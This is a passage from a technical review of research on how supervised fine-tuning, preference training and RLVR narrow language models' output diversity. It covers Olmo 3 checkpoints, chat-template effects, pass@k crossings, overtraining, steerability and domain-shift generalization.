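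Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They used Olmo 3, a later generation of the same family, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The study tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summarization, math, programming, fiction and contested questions of value. The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt, usually with about 500 prompts per task.

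The checkpoints belong to three branches that start from one base model:

- **Think** models reason at length before answering. Their SFT data were about 2.3 million reasoning traces from just two teacher models. DPO and then RLVR, without a KL penalty, followed.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, but their SFT data came from more sources and left out the reasoning traces.
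- **RL-Zero** models skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

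In the Think branch, SFT accounts for the whole net fall in diversity, since the small changes from DPO and RL cancel out. In the Instruct branch, SFT accounts for about 58% of the fall, DPO for 35% and RL for 8%. DPO, the only one of the three stages that trains on preferences, removed 4% of the base model's diversity in the Think branch and 23% in the Instruct branch.

The Instruct figure for SFT combines a loss of diversity in one round of SFT with a partial recovery in the next. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity in its own SFT. The second round, on broader data, brought back 24 percentage points.

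DPO's small effect in the Think branch may also reflect the order of training more than DPO itself. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's outputs are nearly alike, the preferred and rejected answers in the training pairs are both close to what it already produces, so there is little for DPO to make less likely. Their experiment can't test this because no checkpoint was trained with DPO directly from the base model. The two branches also differed in their SFT data, DPO data and starting points, so the study shows that narrowing varies with the data but doesn't isolate the data as the cause.

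The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the Instruct branch, DPO removed 63% of the base model's diversity on predicting a program's output and 53% on summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, DPO added 21%, and RL then removed 37%.

RL-Zero's 93% may overstate the success of reinforcement learning without SFT, because these models also improved much less. They solved 50–61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Some of their variety probably survived because the training changed them so little.

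Sampling settings explain little of the overall result. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended value for the base model is 1.0. The lower setting reduced the base model's embedding distance by 11%, compared with a 62% loss during SFT.

### Chat templates and other effects of format

The Python-interpreter prompt that evened out text-davinci-002's random numbers worked much less well when janus put the same code inside a chat, an early clue in the essay that format matters. Developers usually train assistants on conversations in a fixed template, with special markers where each speaker's turn begins. To test the effect of format systematically, Yun and colleagues kept a model's weights the same and sent it each request either inside its full template or as a bare instruction.

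Researchers compared responses to instructions with and without a template, using five instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters on nine tasks. For questions and story prompts, they drew ten responses to each of 512 prompts and measured embedding distances. For open-ended requests, such as one for a random news item, they drew 1,024 responses, had GPT-4o label each one, and computed the entropy of the labels. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the embedding distance for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from 0.19 to 0.38. The news items were mostly about science with the template, but also covered sports, health and politics without it.

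The template's special markers were only partly responsible for the lower diversity. Replacing them with meaningless markers increased diversity only modestly, and even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", responses were much less varied than with a bare instruction. With the template, the model's next-token entropy was already lower in the first part of the response, so its responses settled early on one kind of answer.

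If a researcher gives the tuned model its template and the base model plain text, both the format and the weights differ, and the researcher may attribute the combined effect to training alone. The extra variety seen without the template may also include worse responses. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Yun and colleagues found that models did worse on GSM8K and on following precise instructions when the format differed from the one used in training.

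Karouzos and colleagues also changed the format by making the Think models answer without reasoning first. They report that this did not restore diversity on any task and conclude that the collapse is in the weights. Their detailed results support this for 12 of the 15 tasks, but not for summarization. Without reasoning, the finished Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 on Reddit posts, close to the base model's 0.35, and from 0.09 to 0.22 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. But quality fell. A judge preferred 50% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries to the reference summary, down from 98%.

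### Supervised fine-tuning can also widen a model

All these studies measure diversity against the base model, so they count any fall as a loss. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, September 2026) instead compares a model's answers with the human answers it is supposed to reproduce. If 60% of survey respondents say yes, a model is too narrow if it answers yes 95% of the time and too varied if it answers yes 50% of the time.

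They measure diversity with the *collision ratio* R, which is the chance that two of the model's answers match, divided by the chance that two answers from the target population match. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the population. For programs and other outputs that rarely match exactly, they replace the chance of a match with average similarity.

A short derivation shows why SFT has no built-in direction. Let p be the target distribution and q the distribution a model learns from a limited sample. Let b be the average error in q over many repetitions of the training. The expected difference between the model's collision probability and the target's is then

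variance of q + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

The first two terms are never negative, so they push toward too little diversity. The third can have either sign. Suppose the corridor robot should copy a 60/30/10 split among three routes but, after too little training, still takes each route a third of the time. The second term is then 0.127 and the third is −0.253, so the robot's choices are too varied unless the variance is large enough to offset the difference.

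They also prove that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most √KL(p‖q). SFT reduces this divergence when it has enough representative data and fits the data well. At a divergence of 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1, so a robot copying the 60/30/10 split has between 1.8 and 2.8 effective routes, compared with 2.2 for the target.

The experimental results are consistent with the theory. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough data, all four came close to the target of 1 on every survey. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the models' ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved toward 1.

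This doesn't contradict the 62% loss in Olmo 3's Think branch, because the surveys supplied answers from many people, whereas the Think models imitated two teachers. A perfect copy of two similar teachers is as narrow as they are, with a collision ratio of 1 relative to them. Imperfect copying can narrow a model further. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of diversity under SFT to models neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting what they learned in pretraining. More data would help with the rare patterns, but it would help with forgetting only if it covered what the model had forgotten.

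Skobelev and colleagues note that the mechanisms that make the optimum of preference training narrow persist however much preference data there is. Fixing this narrowing therefore requires a change to the objective or a larger β. SFT removed more diversity than DPO in both Olmo branches, but broader data can in principle fix its narrowing.

### Missing mistakes and missing alternatives

These measurements mainly test the first of the four claims behind the worry about preference training, which is that training narrows a model's outputs. They support this claim well for SFT and preference training combined. In Olmo 3, preference training accounts for between a few percent and about a third of the narrowing, and this share would probably change with other data or another order of stages.

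For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all outputs and then among only the correct ones, which partly indicates whether the missing outputs were any good. By their estimate, narrowing among correct outputs explains 83% of the fall in variety on a test of following precise instructions and 57–64% on math. On two programming benchmarks, MBPP and HumanEval, it explains 38% and less than 10%, so most of what disappeared there was wrong code. The comparison is imperfect because it needs at least two correct outputs per prompt, and the base model produces them on fewer prompts than the trained models do.

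An output that is correct on an ordinary math problem may still be useless once conditions change, and none of these studies tested conditions in which the favored answer fails. The studies also can't show that a missing answer is unreachable, because sixteen samples are too few and Yun and colleagues recovered a lot of variety without changing the weights, just by removing the template.

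## Tests of whether unused behaviors are lost or only suppressed

Researchers test whether a model can still produce a behavior that has become rare by drawing far more samples, asking for the behavior in the prompt, or retraining the model briefly to see whether the behavior comes back.

If a behavior appears even once in repeated sampling, the model still has it, unless the success was a lucky guess. Repeated failure only sets an upper limit on the behavior's probability, and more samples lower that limit but never bring it to zero. The usual 95% confidence limit is about 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.03% after 10,000. A behavior that appears once in a hundred runs still has about an 8% chance of never appearing in 256, so 256 failures are weak evidence against it.

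Sampling settings also affect whether a behavior appears. Both of the pass@k studies described next sampled only from the most likely next tokens that together made up 95% of the probability, and discarded the rest. A behavior that begins with a discarded token will never appear, however many samples are drawn, even though the model gives it some probability.

A prompt that brings out the behavior without giving the answer away shows that the model can produce it on request. If the prompt fails, a different wording may still work. Retraining is harder to interpret than prompting. Quick recovery suggests that the skill was still there, but the model may have learned it again from the new training. Distinguishing the two requires giving the same training to a model that never had the skill and comparing how quickly each improves.

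### Base models catch up when both models get many attempts

On tasks with checkable answers, researchers report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 10% of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and the second never. Training has raised pass@1 from 10% to 45%. But the base model's pass@10 is 65%, while the trained model's is about 50% because it never solves the second problem. The base model has the higher pass@k when k is seven or more.

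In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found crossings like this in math, programming and visual reasoning. For math, they compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions trained by RLVR. The trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them, usually with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate-level quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. In a separate training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

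More attempts also give a model more chances to reach the right number by bad reasoning. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The results followed the same pattern in programming, where lucky guesses are even less likely because code has to pass a set of tests.

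They also raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. This recovered only part of the difference, so the training had done more than sharpen every choice equally. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse. That penalty is very small, so the result is weak evidence about the larger coefficients common in RLHF.

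Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions its base model could already produce, but does not give it new ones. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) is an apparent counterexample, because its models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, kept a clear lead over their base versions after reinforcement learning. But the study stopped at 16 attempts, too few to test for most of the crossings, where the base model overtakes the trained one.

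Another reply is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained for longer would eventually beat its base model. A 2025 paper on ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) argued that it does, and that the trained model solved problems its base model could not solve however many times it tried. Sampling alone can't establish that the base model would never succeed, since a model with a low success rate can also fail on every one of a finite number of attempts.

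### Collapse as overtraining

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k falls at large k but dispute what Yue and colleagues infer from it. During training, a model typically attempts each problem eight times. If one attempt succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is about one in 700 trillion. More training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still makes the model produce its most likely solutions even more often. Chen and colleagues call this *overtraining*. On their account, average pass@k can fall even when the model has made real gains on other problems.

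Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 math problems for 20 epochs (full passes through the set). Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model therefore lost some of its rarer successes during the later epochs.

The base model failed all 256 attempts on 265 of the 976 test problems. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of those 265 at least once, but by epoch 20 it solved only 38. Over the full training run, it also stopped solving 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

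Some of these changes are noise. If a problem's success rate has not changed and the two batches of 256 attempts contain only one success in total, that success is equally likely to fall in either batch. Five successes would all fall in the later batch only 3% of the time. Only three of the 38 problems gained by epoch 20 had five or more correct attempts, so there is little evidence that this run taught the model to solve new problems. There is stronger evidence of a net decline, because losses outnumbered gains by four to one, and the two would be about equally common if training had changed nothing.

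In another experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems where all eight training attempts had failed. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on both reported test sets, so RLVR does not always reduce it. However, the model may already have been able to solve some of those problems, since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight attempts in a row about two-thirds of the time.

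The 152 losses also do not prove that the model can no longer solve those problems. Its success rates on them may have dropped below about 1% without reaching zero, and the experiment did not test whether a different prompt or brief retraining would bring the solutions back.

### Counting solutions instead of correct answers

Pass@k counts a problem as solved whether the model can produce one correct solution or fifty. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ModeBench, a benchmark whose checker identifies which solution a model found as well as whether it is correct. Its five kinds of task include graph coloring, algebra, Python programming and choosing ingredients under constraints. Different solutions to a graph coloring task are different valid colorings, while different solutions to an algebra task reach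 the same answer by different steps.

Their main measure is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions. Unlike a count of distinct correct answers, it does not rise just because a model becomes more accurate. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on each of the five kinds of task, and this chance fell in 14 of the 15 cases. Before this training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it could do so for only 22.

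Large commercial models are narrow in the same sense. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven, which were correct 99% of the time across the three easiest levels, but two correct answers differed only 23% of the time. Among the models with under 2 billion parameters, two correct answers from the most varied model differed 57% of the time, though it solved only 27% of its problems.

More sampling did not help much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 512 attempts at each of 32 problems per task and level. The Python problems had several hundred valid outcomes on average, and the model found between one and four of them. If each attempt had been equally likely to produce any of 300 outcomes, the model would have found about 80% of them. Without a base version of GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison, nobody can attribute this narrow range to a particular training stage.

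One of their tests takes away an option, much as the parked cart blocks the corridor robot's way. They collected eight answers from a model, removed an option such as an ingredient or color, and checked whether any of the eight still worked. Models trained to rehearse every discovered solution equally were more likely than ordinary RLVR models to have an answer that still worked. This is evidence that varied solutions can be useful when conditions change. The main comparison is between training methods, so it does not measure how much the models lost through RLVR relative to their starting points.

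All of this training used verifiable rewards (RLVR), not human preferences. RLVR gives every correct solution the same reward, so when a model drops one, it does so as a side effect of training. Preference training can give an acceptable but less popular answer a lower reward, which suppresses that answer by design. RLHF, like RLVR, trains on the model's own samples, so a common answer can gain an early lead and keep it. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it lacks this feedback. Chen and colleagues also used no KL penalty, which most RLHF includes. The limits on what finite sampling can prove apply to every kind of training, but a figure such as 152 losses in 711 can't be assumed to hold for a preference-tuned assistant.

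### Asking for several answers at once

For open-ended requests, a user can ask for alternatives directly. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling*, in which the prompt asks for several responses and a probability for each. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five coffee jokes with their probabilities, then drawing one at random. A collapsed model may give the same joke each time someone asks for one, but even its most likely list of five will usually contain five different jokes.

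Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to the annotators who judge outputs. According to Skobelev and colleagues' summary, annotators tend to favor responses to which the base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicts annotators' judgments perfectly will reproduce this *typicality bias*.

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much a slight bias can do. Suppose the reward for each answer includes a small bonus, α·log π_ref(y), for being likely under the base model. With r(y) as the rest of the reward, the optimum becomes

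π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r(y)/β)

Equally good answers no longer keep their base proportions. If α and β are both 0.1, the exponent on π_ref is 2, and three such answers with base probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, with a bonus of this size, people choose an answer over an equally good one with half its base probability only 51.7% of the time. Hardly any annotator would notice such a small preference, but training would still amplify it.

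Verbalized sampling may help mostly because it asks for a list of answers, rather than because it asks for their probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many valid answers. A single answer covered 6% of the possibilities on average. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, the plain request covered 93% and verbalized sampling covered 87%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the plain request covered 92% and verbalized sampling covered 94%.

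These answers were evidently suppressed rather than lost, since a one-line request brought them back. The same might be true of GPT-5.6 Sol's missing solutions. All 512 of its attempts used the same prompt, so they do not show whether the model could have found more if asked for several different solutions.

### When instructions stop working

A list helps only if the model can still produce the alternatives. Dierking and colleagues tested whether strong training in one direction removes that ability. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the schedule open. The questions cover six contrasts in values, and each training run favored one side of one contrast. The researchers held back 1,536 questions for testing, including every question about work or family.

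At test time, the model received a description of one side's principle and an instruction to answer accordingly. It counted as steerable on a question only if it followed the instructions for both sides. Before training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of the test questions. After three epochs of SFT toward one side, it chose that side by default on every question and was steerable on 0.9%.

The researchers also asked the model which of the two answers expressed a given principle, to check whether it was failing to follow instructions it could still interpret. Its success rate fell from 76% to 11%, and it also failed this recognition task on most of the questions where steering failed. Steering therefore failed mainly because the model no longer matched answers to principles, although it sometimes identified the right answer and still did not give it.

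Dierking and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO on pairs that always preferred the same side. The model's default responses collapsed almost completely to that side at every regularization strength. Steerability stayed above 80% with the strongest regularization toward the starting model but fell below 25% with the weakest. Preference training can therefore narrow a model's default while leaving the alternative available on request, but training with weaker regularization can take that alternative away.

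The damage was smaller in ordinary writing than in the multiple-choice results. When Llama-3.1 answered in its own words, another model rated how well each answer followed the instruction, on a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side. For instructions against the trained side, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12 after SFT. The model could still argue for the opposing side, even though it almost never picked that side when given a pair of options.

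Dierking and colleagues designed the training to be one-sided, and they note that deployed models learn from many objectives at once. Their experiments show that one-sided training can reduce steerability, but don't show how much steerability a commercial assistant has lost.

### Bringing a behavior back with brief training

Dierking and colleagues then trained the collapsed Llama models further on recognition questions alone, with examples for both sides. Steerability on the test questions rose from 0.9% to 95%, but the models still chose the originally trained side by default on 90% of questions. By this test, the ability to take the other side was suppressed rather than lost, even though instructions had almost entirely stopped eliciting it.

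The recovery may include some new learning. The researchers point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so practice on one could directly help with the other. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 46% of questions at the start, 31% after one-sided training and 66% after recognition training, so the recognition training did more than restore what the one-sided training had removed. Giving the original model the same recognition training would help separate recovery from new learning.

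### Why some training forgets less

A model can also lose skills unrelated to the new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared this forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. The reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. They then tested the language model on unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while SFT often eroded them.

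Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far each method moves the model. Suppose the corridor robot takes routes A, B and C on 60%, 30% and 10% of its runs, and only A and B get it past the crate. If it is trained only on its own successful runs, it ends up taking A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. If it is instead trained to imitate demonstrations that all use B, it takes B every time. Both policies always succeed, but the KL divergence from the original policy is 0.11 for the first and 1.20 for the second. They prove that, of all the policies that always succeed, the one produced by discarding failures is the closest to the original.

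In a small image-classification experiment, the divergence on the new task predicted forgetting on the old one with an R² of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). For the language models, the R² was 0.71. The researchers also built SFT data that changed the small model as little as possible, and SFT then forgot less than reinforcement learning. In that experiment, forgetting depended on the distribution the model learned, not on the algorithm.

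The most relevant result for preference training concerns SimPO, a method related to DPO that learns from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. In a comparison on the science questions, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while two methods that trained on the model's own samples caused less. RLHF also trains on the model's own samples, so it may protect unrelated skills better than training on fixed pairs does. However, the comparison covered only one task and one small model, and the pairs were based on whether answers were correct, not on human judgments.

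A model can keep its old skills and still drop alternatives on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the successful policy closest to the starting one, which would preserve the two-to-one ratio between A and B. Under the equation that Sinha and colleagues derived for ordinary gradient training, the ratio shifts further toward A, and the ModeBench results look more like that. A robot might still be able to open drawers but stop using one of its two working routes past the crate.

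*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) gave more weight during supervised fine-tuning to tokens to which the starting model already assigned high probability. Pass@16 on math was 14.76 points higher when these weights came from the starting model than when they came from the model as it changed during training. This fits the idea that staying close to the starting model preserves alternatives, but the score was measured on the task being trained, not on unrelated skills.

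One result from Dierking and colleagues fits less well with *RL's Razor*. Llama-3.1's free-text steerability, averaged over instructions toward both sides, was 5.85 after SFT but between 4.3 and 5.5 after RLHF, depending on β. Their version of RLHF calculated rewards over two fixed options instead of sampling answers. Its KL penalty also covered only those two options, so it did not limit drift in anything else the model might write. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of *RL's Razor*, but it is a reason not to assume that every method called RLHF will forget less than SFT.

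### Whether a user would know to ask

No behavior in these studies failed all three probes, so none is a confirmed case of loss. The alternatives that people can easily list, such as different answers to a simple question, look suppressed. In Dierking and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, a user, who can only write prompts, could not recover the opposing views, but a developer, who can retrain the model, could. The ability to solve the 152 math problems that Chen and colleagues' model began to fail could belong to either group or be lost.

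Users need some knowledge to recover an alternative by prompting. The steering instructions stated the principle the model should follow, so even a fully steerable model mainly helps people who already know what they want. Asking for several different approaches requires less knowledge, since the user only has to suspect that the usual answer won't work. But someone in an unfamiliar situation may not suspect this, particularly if the model gives the same confident answer every time.

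Software that runs a model without supervision can retry when a check fails, but GPT-5.6 Sol's 512 attempts show that retrying the same prompt may keep producing the same few solutions. To get different ones, the software would have to change the prompt, and someone would have to program it to do so before conditions changed.

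## Performance of preference-tuned language models under domain shift

If preference training often removed behaviors that matter in new conditions, tuned models should lose some or all of their advantage when the inputs change. Two studies tested this in language models and measured how varied the models' outputs were.

Both report a *generalization gap*, which is the score on the training domain minus the score on the new domain. The gap is easy to misread because it can grow even when the model improves on the new domain. If training raises a model's score from 50% to 90% on familiar inputs and from 30% to 50% on unfamiliar ones, the gap doubles from 20 points to 40. Someone choosing a model for the new domain should compare the 30% with the 50%. The gap helps estimate how much a score from the training domain will overstate performance elsewhere.

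### RLHF and SFT on easier and harder shifts

Kirk and colleagues tested LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, on two tasks. The first was summarization, where they trained models on about 120,000 summarized Reddit posts and 64,000 human comparisons, then tested them on news articles. For the second, they took LLaMA models that other researchers had trained to follow instructions and tested them on two less familiar sets of instructions. The easier set, AlpacaEval, collects requests from several public datasets. The harder set contains requests with several connected steps, such as listing the contents of a first aid kit and explaining why each item is important. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer.

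RLHF beat SFT on all five test sets, familiar and unfamiliar, but it had a less clear advantage in the gap between performance on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The two methods had about the same gap on news summaries and on AlpacaEval, although RLHF's win rate in direct comparisons with SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions. RLHF had a much smaller gap only on the multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow with the size of the shift, but two shifted test sets for one task are weak evidence of a trend.

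The evidence that RLHF narrows outputs comes from summarization. Initial experiments on instruction following found no meaningful difference in diversity, possibly because the diversity measures suit short outputs. Instruction following therefore offers the best evidence that RLHF generalizes well, but no evidence that it narrows outputs. In summarization, RLHF scored higher on news, but its generalization gap was no smaller.

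Even the higher score on news is uncertain. To check GPT-4's judgments, the researchers had people rate each model's summaries of 25 news articles. GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the reference 24% of the time, and preferred the SFT model's summary to the reference 8% of the time. The human raters preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The human ratings don't confirm an advantage for RLHF, though 25 articles are too few to rule one out.

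A second set of experiments used OPT, an older family of models, and held back Reddit posts that differed from the training posts in length, sentiment or forum. The most extreme narrowing in the study occurred here, at 6.7 billion parameters. The embedding distance between summaries of the same post was 0.06 for the RLHF model and 0.45 for SFT, while the distance between summaries of different posts was 0.73 for both. The RLHF model wrote almost the same summary each time it was given the same post, but it still wrote different summaries for different posts. It also outscored SFT on the held-back posts, although a reward model did the scoring, which may favor RLHF because RLHF trains a policy to score well on a similar reward model.

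Kirk and colleagues also varied the KL penalty, setting β to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. At higher values, the summaries were generally worse and those for the same post were less varied, although under the formula for the optimal policy they should be more varied. The researchers don't explain why. Training probably stopped well short of the optimum, and developers can't rely on β alone to trade quality against variety.

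### A wider gap with a better score

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with newer models and more training methods in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, which is separate from their study of the Olmo 3 checkpoints. They started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B and compared SFT with five preference methods. DPO, ORPO and KTO learn from a fixed dataset, though KTO uses single outputs labeled good or bad instead of pairs. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train on the model's own outputs. Both used a learned reward model, so they count as RLHF here, even though GRPO is better known from RLVR.

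The researchers used GPT-5-nano to compare each output with a human-written reference. The table shows the percentage of Llama-3.1-8B's summaries that GPT-5-nano chose over the reference, and the embedding distance between repeated summaries of the same news article. The models in the four rows from SFT to GRPO were trained only on Reddit data.

| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Distance between summaries |
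|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | not reported |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 0.46 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 0.24 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 0.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| SFT on Reddit and news | 61.6 | 57.3 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| SFT on synthetic news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 | 12.3 | 0.07 |

Adding DPO to SFT raised the Reddit score by 30 points and the news score by 22. The gap between them therefore grew by 8 points, even though the model became much better at summarizing news. Karouzos and colleagues describe methods such as DPO as brittle under domain shift. That is a fair warning against predicting the news score from the Reddit score, but not a reason to prefer the SFT model for news.

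DPO, PPO and GRPO scored within two points of one another on news. Their gaps (Reddit score minus news score) range from −15 to 32 almost entirely because their Reddit scores range from 44% to 90%. PPO has the lowest gap because it made the model worse at summarizing Reddit posts than the SFT model it started from. A developer who chose PPO over DPO for its lower gap would gain less than two points on news and lose 46 on Reddit.

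With only Reddit training data, all three methods also made the summaries of each article more alike than SFT did, but their models scored more than 20 points higher on news than the SFT model. GRPO kept much more variety than PPO but didn't score better on news. In this test, a less varied model could still transfer well, and keeping more variety didn't noticeably raise average quality.

Other results show how much the outcome depends on the details:

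- ORPO, trained on the same Reddit data, reached only 35.3% on news, no better than SFT, although its summaries were less varied (0.32).
- DPO applied directly to the base model, without SFT first, scored 85.2% on Reddit and 38.3% on news. Its gap of 46.9 points is the largest in the summarization tests.
- Changing the order of two SFT stages moved the news score by 21 points. The model did better when it saw news first and Reddit second (56.4%) than the other way round (35.2%).
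- On OLMo-3-7B, the gap was −1.0 for DPO and 8.3 for GRPO when both used only Reddit data, so DPO did not have the wider gap.

Karouzos and colleagues attribute DPO's wide gap to repeated training on the same fixed preferences, which strengthens patterns specific to Reddit. They think GRPO avoids this because its training samples change along with the model. The explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B better than OLMo-3-7B.

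### Training on the new domain

The models with the highest scores on news had already been trained on news. To make the training examples, Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, summarize news articles. For methods that need comparisons, they marked the larger model's summary as better than the original human-written one.

SFT on these synthetic summaries gave the 83.4% in the table, and DPO on them reached 78.5%. But the embedding distance between summaries of the same article fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO. These models scored well despite their low diversity, so low diversity doesn't always make a model bad at a task.

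They are weaker evidence about new conditions because they had already been trained on news. In the corridor example, this is like letting the robot practice with the cart in place before testing it there. SFT on synthetic summaries of Reddit posts raised the news score from 36.1% to only 44.2%, so most of the improvement depended on training on news text. A tenth of the synthetic news data was enough to reach the same score. When developers know what the new conditions will be, a small amount of data from those conditions may help far more than preserving variety, but this doesn't help with conditions nobody foresaw.

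High scores did not require as much narrowing as SFT produced. GRPO with the synthetic data reached 80.2% on news, about three points below SFT, with an embedding distance of 0.25. The SFT model's extreme uniformity seems to be mainly a side effect of copying one teacher.

The scoring may also favor the synthetic data. GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's news summary over the human-written one in 96.5% of 200 pairs. The same judge then scored the trained models against human-written summaries, so a model could score well by imitating the larger model's style.

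### What win rates miss

The judge evaluated one summary at a time, so it did not penalize repetition across articles. After DPO on synthetic data, the model's summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began "The article discusses" and continued in a similar way. Karouzos and colleagues used exact matching and found this pattern in about 10% of the model's summaries but only about 0.2% of human-written ones. The larger model used it at nearly the same rate as its student. Each summary is acceptable on its own, so a reader would notice the repetition only after seeing several.

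A judge can also miss that a model has brought the wrong style into a new domain. In a second test, the researchers trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on questions from a cooking forum. The gaps were close to zero, which suggested that helpfulness carries over easily. When the researchers repeated the scoring with a judge told to expect the manner of a professional cook, the DPO model trained only on engineering answers fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while a model trained on synthetic cooking answers rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

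One example comes close to showing a lost behavior. A user asked why recipes put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. The base model replied, as a cook might, that they flavor the gravy. After training on engineering answers, the model replied like an engineer, saying that the vegetables stop the bird from sticking and soak up fat that might smoke or catch fire. But this is a single reply from each model, and nobody tested whether the tuned model would give the gravy answer if asked to reply as a cook.

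The scores are also uncertain. On the forum questions, GPT-5-nano agreed with individual human raters 62–80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with one another. The researchers did not run a similar check for summaries, where the methods differ most.

The third test, on safety, gives a clearer example of preference training undoing a useful behavior. Models were trained to handle requests about cybercrime safely and then tested on requests about violence. The score was the percentage of responses that an automated filter did not classify as unsafe. SFT on synthetic safe answers to requests about violence brought OLMo-3-7B to 95.6% on that domain, but DPO on the same synthetic data then lowered the score to 63.1%. KTO and ORPO kept it above 95%, so the drop came from something about DPO on this model, not from preference training in general. DPO also lowered the score on cybercrime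 requests, from 99.8% to 74.5%, so a change of domain can't be the whole cause.

### Average quality and fallback behaviors

A model's average score can rise even if the model has lost fallback behaviors. When DPO raised the news score from 36% to 58%, the tuned model may have done better on 22 of every 100 articles and worse on none, or better on 40 and worse on 18. To tell which, researchers would have to compare the two models article by article. Where the tuned model did worse, they would then have to check whether the earlier model succeeded by doing something the tuned model no longer does. Neither study reports this comparison.

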